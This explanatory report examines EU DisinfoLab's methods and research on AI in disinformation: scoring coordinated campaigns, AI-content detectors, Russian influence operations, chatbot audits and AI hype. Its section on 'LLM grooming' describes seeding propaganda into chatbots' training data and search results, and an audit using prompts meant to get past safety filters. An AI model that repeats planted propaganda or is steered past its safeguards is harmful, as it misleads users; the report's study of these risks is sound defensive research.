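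Romero-Vicente scored three campaigns that other investigators had already studied:

| Campaign | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Overload | Pro-Russian actors urged European newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify false stories, to waste their time | 64% |
| TikTok network | More than 12,800 accounts spread false corruption claims about a former Ukrainian defence minister | 64% |
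| "Save the Children" | Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took over a charity hashtag in 2020 | 32% |

Operation Overload scored 64% because it met 32 of the 50 indicators, including identical text, synchronised posting and AI-generated images. Each indicator adds two percentage points, so a shared IP address would count as much as a few spelling mistakes, although the address is much stronger evidence.

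Missing data may also lower the score, because the formula appears to treat an indicator as absent if investigators could not check it or the original study did not cover it. Suppose ten of the 50 indicators had been impossible to check for Operation Overload. Counting only the other 40 would raise the score from 64% to 80% and turn the gauge green. A low score can therefore mean that a campaign is innocent or that researchers had little access to data.

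EU DisinfoLab's name for the result, "probability score", is misleading. If 64% were a probability, about 64 of every 100 campaigns with that score would turn out to be CIB. Checking this would require scoring many campaigns already known to be CIB or not. In the TikTok case, investigators had already exposed a network of thousands of accounts, so the chance that it was coordinated was far higher than 64%.

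The QAnon campaign scored highly for distribution and impact, although most of its posts seemed to spread organically and there were few signs of false identities or central control. Some of its 32% score therefore reflects popularity, which isn't evidence of deception.

None of the three cases was an innocent campaign, so they can't show how often the method would wrongly flag one. A protest by real people might produce a sudden spike in posts, similar posting times, shared hashtags, matching profile pictures, single-topic accounts, a tightly connected network, press coverage and support from celebrities. If each counts as one indicator, the protest scores 16% and stays in the red zone. Five more indicators, such as unusually high numbers of likes or new accounts with incomplete profiles, would raise the score to 26% and move the gauge to yellow.

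EU DisinfoLab could test this on campaigns that investigators have judged to be organic. One possible example, from Grégoire's 2021 posts, is the online criticism of Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in 2020. The analysis company Graphika considered it organic partly because it came from varied communities, many interested mainly in entertainment. More than 60% of the accounts had used the hashtag #OustDuterte in only one tweet. Until someone scores cases like this, the method is better used as a checklist. Its tables show which signs the researchers found, so readers can judge the evidence without relying on the total.

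### Software that detects AI content

Investigators still sometimes need to know whether AI made a particular file. A detector learns statistical traces from examples of real and AI-made media, then looks for them in new files. Compression can erase those traces, and a new generator may leave different ones.

The veraAI partners combined such checks with network analysis. In a tutorial on a network of accounts that posted about the Pope's illness, they picked out a Facebook profile named Molly Katherine, whose photograph a detector identified as AI-generated. The image alone is weak evidence, since people use AI portraits for many reasons, but it becomes more useful when the account also repeatedly posts at the same time as others.

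Other veraAI tools find copies, whether or not AI made the original. The partners analysed 8,638 videos from four platforms around Germany's 2025 election and found 78 groups of accounts, the largest with 22 members, that shared matching videos in a coordinated pattern. They also compared nearly 4,000 TikTok videos by sound and by description. Each method revealed almost the same network, but using both revealed more links than either alone. These tests measured how well the software finds copies and coordination, so they don't show how accurately a detector recognises AI content.

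In October 2025 EU DisinfoLab hosted a webinar on TRIED, a set of criteria for AI detectors from WITNESS, and warned in the announcement that most detectors perform inadequately in real-world use. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) argues that developers should judge detectors by their practical effect. A detector should work on the poor-quality files that journalists receive and explain its result in terms they can understand. It should also be accessible to the people who need it and work fairly across different populations. In an earlier version of the criteria, anlen (2024) also asked for regular updates and advised against relying on a detector without other verification.

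WITNESS's experience running the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which analyses suspected deepfakes, supports these demands. Its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the force's cases gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor file quality or unrepresentative training data. The force's cases were probably harder than average, because people are more likely to ask for help with files they can't verify themselves, but those are also the files for which a detector would be most useful.

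Laboratory tests can hide such failures if they cover too few generators. WITNESS, Microsoft and Northwestern University tried to correct this by collecting more than 50,000 AI-made images, videos and audio files. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) criticises an earlier test set that covered only eight image generators, half of them versions of the same model. A detector can do well on such a set by learning one model's peculiarities. The new collection has relatively few examples from each of many generators, and its makers plan to keep adding new ones.

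In August 2026, Indicator fooled nearly all of the AI companies' own detection tools. These tools had an easier task than a general detector, because they only had to recognise marks that the same company had added.

People can also use detection to deceive. After President Biden withdrew from the election in July 2024, conspiracy theorists claimed he was dead. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024) describes a widely shared video that then used a fake forensic analysis to claim that Biden's voice on a call was AI-generated. A detector that gives only a percentage is easy to imitate in this way. If it also shows which part of a recording led to the result, other experts can check the claim.

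## How far AI changes influence operations

The warning that AI strengthens influence operations combines four claims: operators can make more content for less money, the content is more convincing, chatbots give it a new route to the public, and the content changes more minds. Evidence from a single campaign can support one of these claims and contradict another.

In The Geopost interview *Disinformation is becoming more sophisticated*, Alaphilippe said AI is "not as much important as what happens after you create deepfakes", because operators always need platforms to spread them. This is an investigator's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the campaign EU DisinfoLab is best known for.

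### More content at lower cost

The Doppelganger operation was already large before generative AI came into wide use. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) exposed it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The operators had copied the designs of at least 17 news outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, and bought similar domain names. They filled the cloned sites with fake articles, videos and polls, promoted them through Facebook pages and fake profiles, and blocked visitors from outside the target country. The German news site T-Online had already uncovered part of the network, and the Swedish foundation Qurium carried out the technical analysis. EU DisinfoLab found many signs of Russian involvement but did not name a culprit. Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies that December.

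Doppelganger's operators had to pay for domains, hosting and advertising, and Meta estimated that they spent about $105,000 on its ads. A language model reduces none of these costs, but it can make the articles cheaper to produce and more fluent. That would have helped, since many of the stories were poorly written, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022).

Other organisations documented Doppelganger's later use of generative AI. The hub lists a May 2024 report on it by OpenAI. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) also describe the operation as using AI-generated content to impersonate news outlets, governments and think tanks, but judge that it still failed to attract significant engagement. Data from Bavarian intelligence, which the hub reproduces, show 828,842 clicks on 7,983 separate campaigns between May 2023 and July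 2024, an average of just over 100 clicks each. The data come from only two servers and leave out the operation's first year, so the true total is probably higher.

CopyCop, another Russian operation, is better evidence of falling costs. Its operators use language models to plagiarise, translate and rewrite articles from real news media, and they set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A small team could hardly have written so much by hand. Some articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model, which suggests that nobody checked the articles before publishing them.

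Content that takes little effort to make can also do damage without a large audience. Operation Overload, for example, tries to waste fact-checkers' time. The company CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech have done the main research on it and published their third report in June 2025. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024, and more than 180 people and institutions whose identities the operators used. The operators imitated the voices of journalists and public figures and spread the results on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok.

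A fact-checker who spent two hours on each of 600 fakes would need 30 weeks. An operator with an AI voice generator can make a fake in much less than two hours, so the operation can succeed in wasting fact-checkers' time even if the public never sees its videos. CheckFirst says the use of AI is increasing, but it describes the material as "often AI-generated or deceptively edited", so it is unclear how many of the fakes needed AI. It advises journalists not to report on single fakes without explaining the campaign behind them.

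EU DisinfoLab hosted the researchers in September 2025. It announced that the campaign had hit "record numbers on all metrics", including content creation, impersonation and the number of targets. These metrics measure the operators' activity rather than how many people they fooled.

Output is also easy to overcount. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026), written with government bodies and other investigators, warns that duplicate reports of the same operations have led to "inflated perceptions of scale". The report groups incidents by the behaviour, tools and tactics that probably belong to the same actor, a method that the French agency VIGINUM developed. It identifies five such sets in Russian operations against Europe: Doppelganger, Undercut, Storm-1516, Overload and a group of pro-Russian media brands. One Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency,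 runs three of them, so someone who read separate reports on those three might think that three organisations were at work.

Some evidence suggests that people are seeing more falsehoods. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimates that misinformation made up about 25% of the TikTok posts in its sample, weighted by how many people saw them, up from about 20% in the first measurement. On YouTube the share rose from about 8.5% to 12%. These figures include falsehoods that people made without AI, so they don't show that AI caused the increase.

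### More convincing content

In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would make propaganda more credible, more persuasive and harder to discover. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared such expectations with investigations by Graphika and others. They found that operators worked faster and on a larger scale, but the quality of their content stayed low. Typical faults included poor grammar, garbled text in images, stiff video presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI generator's watermark. One Chinese network passed off state television reports as independent news but left the broadcaster's logo on some pictures.

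Operation Undercut, which the security company Recorded Future exposed in 2024, follows this pattern. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, Graphika saw accounts linked to Undercut post AI-made cartoons and AI-enhanced videos that accused President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption. Graphika found that only the network's own accounts and a set of accounts that regularly amplify it engaged with the posts. Cartoons don't need to look real, so AI mostly saved the operators the cost of hiring an illustrator.

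Storm-1516 is harder to reconcile with the view that the threat is small. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025) credits the network with the most viral hoaxes against Ukraine and reports that researchers at Clemson University identified it in December 2023. Büyükkaya, an analyst at the security company EclecticIQ, found that it used generative AI to make images discrediting European leaders after they visited President Zelensky in Kyiv. The aim was probably to turn the leaders' own voters against them, though Büyükkaya had only medium confidence in this. The network's wide reach doesn't show that AI was the cause, since a well-chosen rumour about a famous person can spread with a crude picture or none.

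Graphika's conclusion has two weaknesses. Investigators find careless operations more easily than careful ones, so a collection of exposed campaigns will contain too many with bad grammar and visible watermarks, and may miss fluent ones with realistic voices. The report also dates from November 2025 and describes the tools operators had chosen, which were often not the best available even then. Although it is good evidence that many propagandists cared little about quality, it is only weak evidence that they couldn't have achieved it.

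Imitated voices are the most plausible exception. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*, the think tank ISD found 135 items from Operation Overload in the first three months of 2025. More than three-quarters of the organisations these items impersonated were media outlets, universities or law enforcement bodies. A familiar voice and logo give a false claim authority that an unknown account lacks. But Graphika found Overload's voiceovers poor and saw little sign that they reached people outside the network.

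### Chatbots as a new channel

A propagandist who can't attract readers may still reach people through a chatbot, which is the aim of LLM grooming. The propaganda may enter a model's training data, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web for an answer. Web search is the quicker route because the propagandist doesn't have to wait for a new model.

Concern centres on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material in bulk. Pulse-Z, a news site, cites an ISD finding that the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 in 2024. EU DisinfoLab has publicised the theory that the network has seeded LLMs, but has not adopted it. When it announced Sophia Freuden's webinar on the subject in April 2025, it wrote that the network "appears to have mass-seeded LLMs", but noted that her opinions were not necessarily its own.

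Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested a rival explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda, even if none of it was written for chatbots.

The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 English-language prompts on 22 April 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from an earlier audit by NewsGuard, three covered well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia.

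The false claim was supported in 21 answers, or 5%, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of these. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all of them from Copilot. Four of these answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

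NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as false. The choice of questions clearly matters, since all 34 citations in the new study came from the ten narrow prompts and none from the three about well-known falsehoods. An ordinary user who asks about a famous hoax would probably get a correct answer.

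This pattern supports the data void explanation, but it doesn't rule out grooming. An operator who wanted chatbots to cite propaganda would do best to publish on subjects nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. Counting links also can't show whether a model absorbed a claim in training, because the model could repeat that claim without citing a source. The study is also small, with 416 answers collected on a single day to 13 questions, a fraction of what people ask chatbots.

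The two explanations suggest different remedies. If grooming is the main problem, AI companies should exclude known propaganda sites from their training data and search results. For data voids, Alyukov and colleagues suggest warnings on poorly covered topics and more support for journalism that could fill the gaps. Even if a company blocked the Pravda sites, its chatbot could still rely on another unknown site for claims about an Armenian laboratory.

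### From reach to changed minds

Suppose a fake video in which a candidate confesses to taking bribes gets a million views. That count doesn't show whether the video changed 100,000 votes or none. Some of the views may come from bots. Some viewers already despised the candidate, others recognise the fake, and a few share it to mock it.

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) examines six methods for assessing the impact of disinformation. It separates potential impact, which researchers infer from traces such as views, shares and the number of platforms, from effective impact, meaning changes in attitudes or actions offline. Proving effective impact usually requires research on people, because an analyst must show that those people would have thought or acted differently without the falsehood. EU DisinfoLab found that most of the methods do not clearly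 separate the two kinds of impact, and that all six involve some speculation.

Only two of the six explain in practical terms how to score impact. The Breakout Scale, by the investigator Ben Nimmo, rates an operation by how many platforms and communities it has reached, and whether it has spread to mainstream media or led to policy changes or calls for violence. EU DisinfoLab's Impact-Risk Index scores individual hoaxes.

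Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) revised the index to account for AI. It now gives extra points for AI-written replies, AI-managed accounts, undisclosed AI personas and photorealistic AI images, and counts AI translation towards the top score for language. The final score is the average of eight indicators, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies these rules to two invented hoaxes. In the first, an unknown person publishes a false text post on X in one language, and it gets two million views and 200,000 shares. In the second, an AI persona posts a realistic AI video on YouTube in several languages, with AI-written replies but no real audience.

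| Indicator | Viral text post | Unseen AI video |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and reactions | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Views | 1 | 0 |
| Platforms and coordination | 0 | 0.25 |
| Languages | 0 | 1 |
| Mainstream media coverage | 0 | 0 |
| Type of actor | 0 | 0.33 |
| Format | 0 | 1 |
| Call to action | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.22 (low)** | **0.35 (moderate)** |

The index gives the video that nobody watched a higher score than the post that has already reached two million people. That post is hardly a low risk, though Miguel Serrano and colleagues could reply that the index measures risk and that a video in several languages might still spread. Giving the video extra points also presupposes that AI makes hoaxes more harmful. Serrano and colleagues argue, for instance, that people are more likely to believe a persona they take for a human, which is plausible, but the index can't test it.

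EU DisinfoLab is more careful when it discusses particular campaigns. In 2022 Alaphilippe said the public data raised doubts about Doppelganger's success, and the hub still advises caution about the campaign's impact. It also recommends an article by the scholar Thomas Rid on how Russian propagandists benefit when others exaggerate their achievements. Contractors can show exaggerated reports to their funders as proof of success.

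EU DisinfoLab found that the existing methods also treat psychological and social effects, such as changes of mind, only briefly and offer no clear way to measure them. Researchers could measure these effects with an experiment, choosing at random who sees the candidate's fake confession and then comparing what the two groups believe about the candidate and how they intend to vote. But an experiment makes people watch a clip they might otherwise scroll past, so it could overstate the effect of a real campaign.

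### AI hype as possible disinformation

EU DisinfoLab scheduled its webinar on AI hype for 5 November 2026. Its *From expertise to action against disinformation* outlines the webinar's argument that hype may work as disinformation as well as sell products. Hype, on this view, distorts the facts, concentrates money and power, silences critics and misleads users. It can also lead policymakers into commitments that are hard to reverse. For example, a government that believes AI will soon run its public services may dismiss staff and sign long contracts before anyone has tested the systems.

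Some hype misleads people about facts they could check. In 2026 EU DisinfoLab's AI hub listed an article about Emma-5, an Italian chatbot that its makers withdrew after five days because it failed at basic reasoning. The article presents the chatbot as an example of the gap between marketing and real technological independence. If a company knows its product can't do what it advertises, the advertisement could meet EU DisinfoLab's definition of disinformation, which covers deception for economic gain.

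Most hype consists of predictions. Nobody can verify a forecast about 2030 today, and many people who make extravagant forecasts believe them. Some forecasts that sounded like hype have come true. EU DisinfoLab's definition therefore excludes sincere optimism, even when it leads to harmful policies. A looser definition would also cover exaggerated fears. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judge that researchers' expectations of sophisticated AI propaganda were "largely overstated", but few people would accuse those researchers of spreading disinformation.
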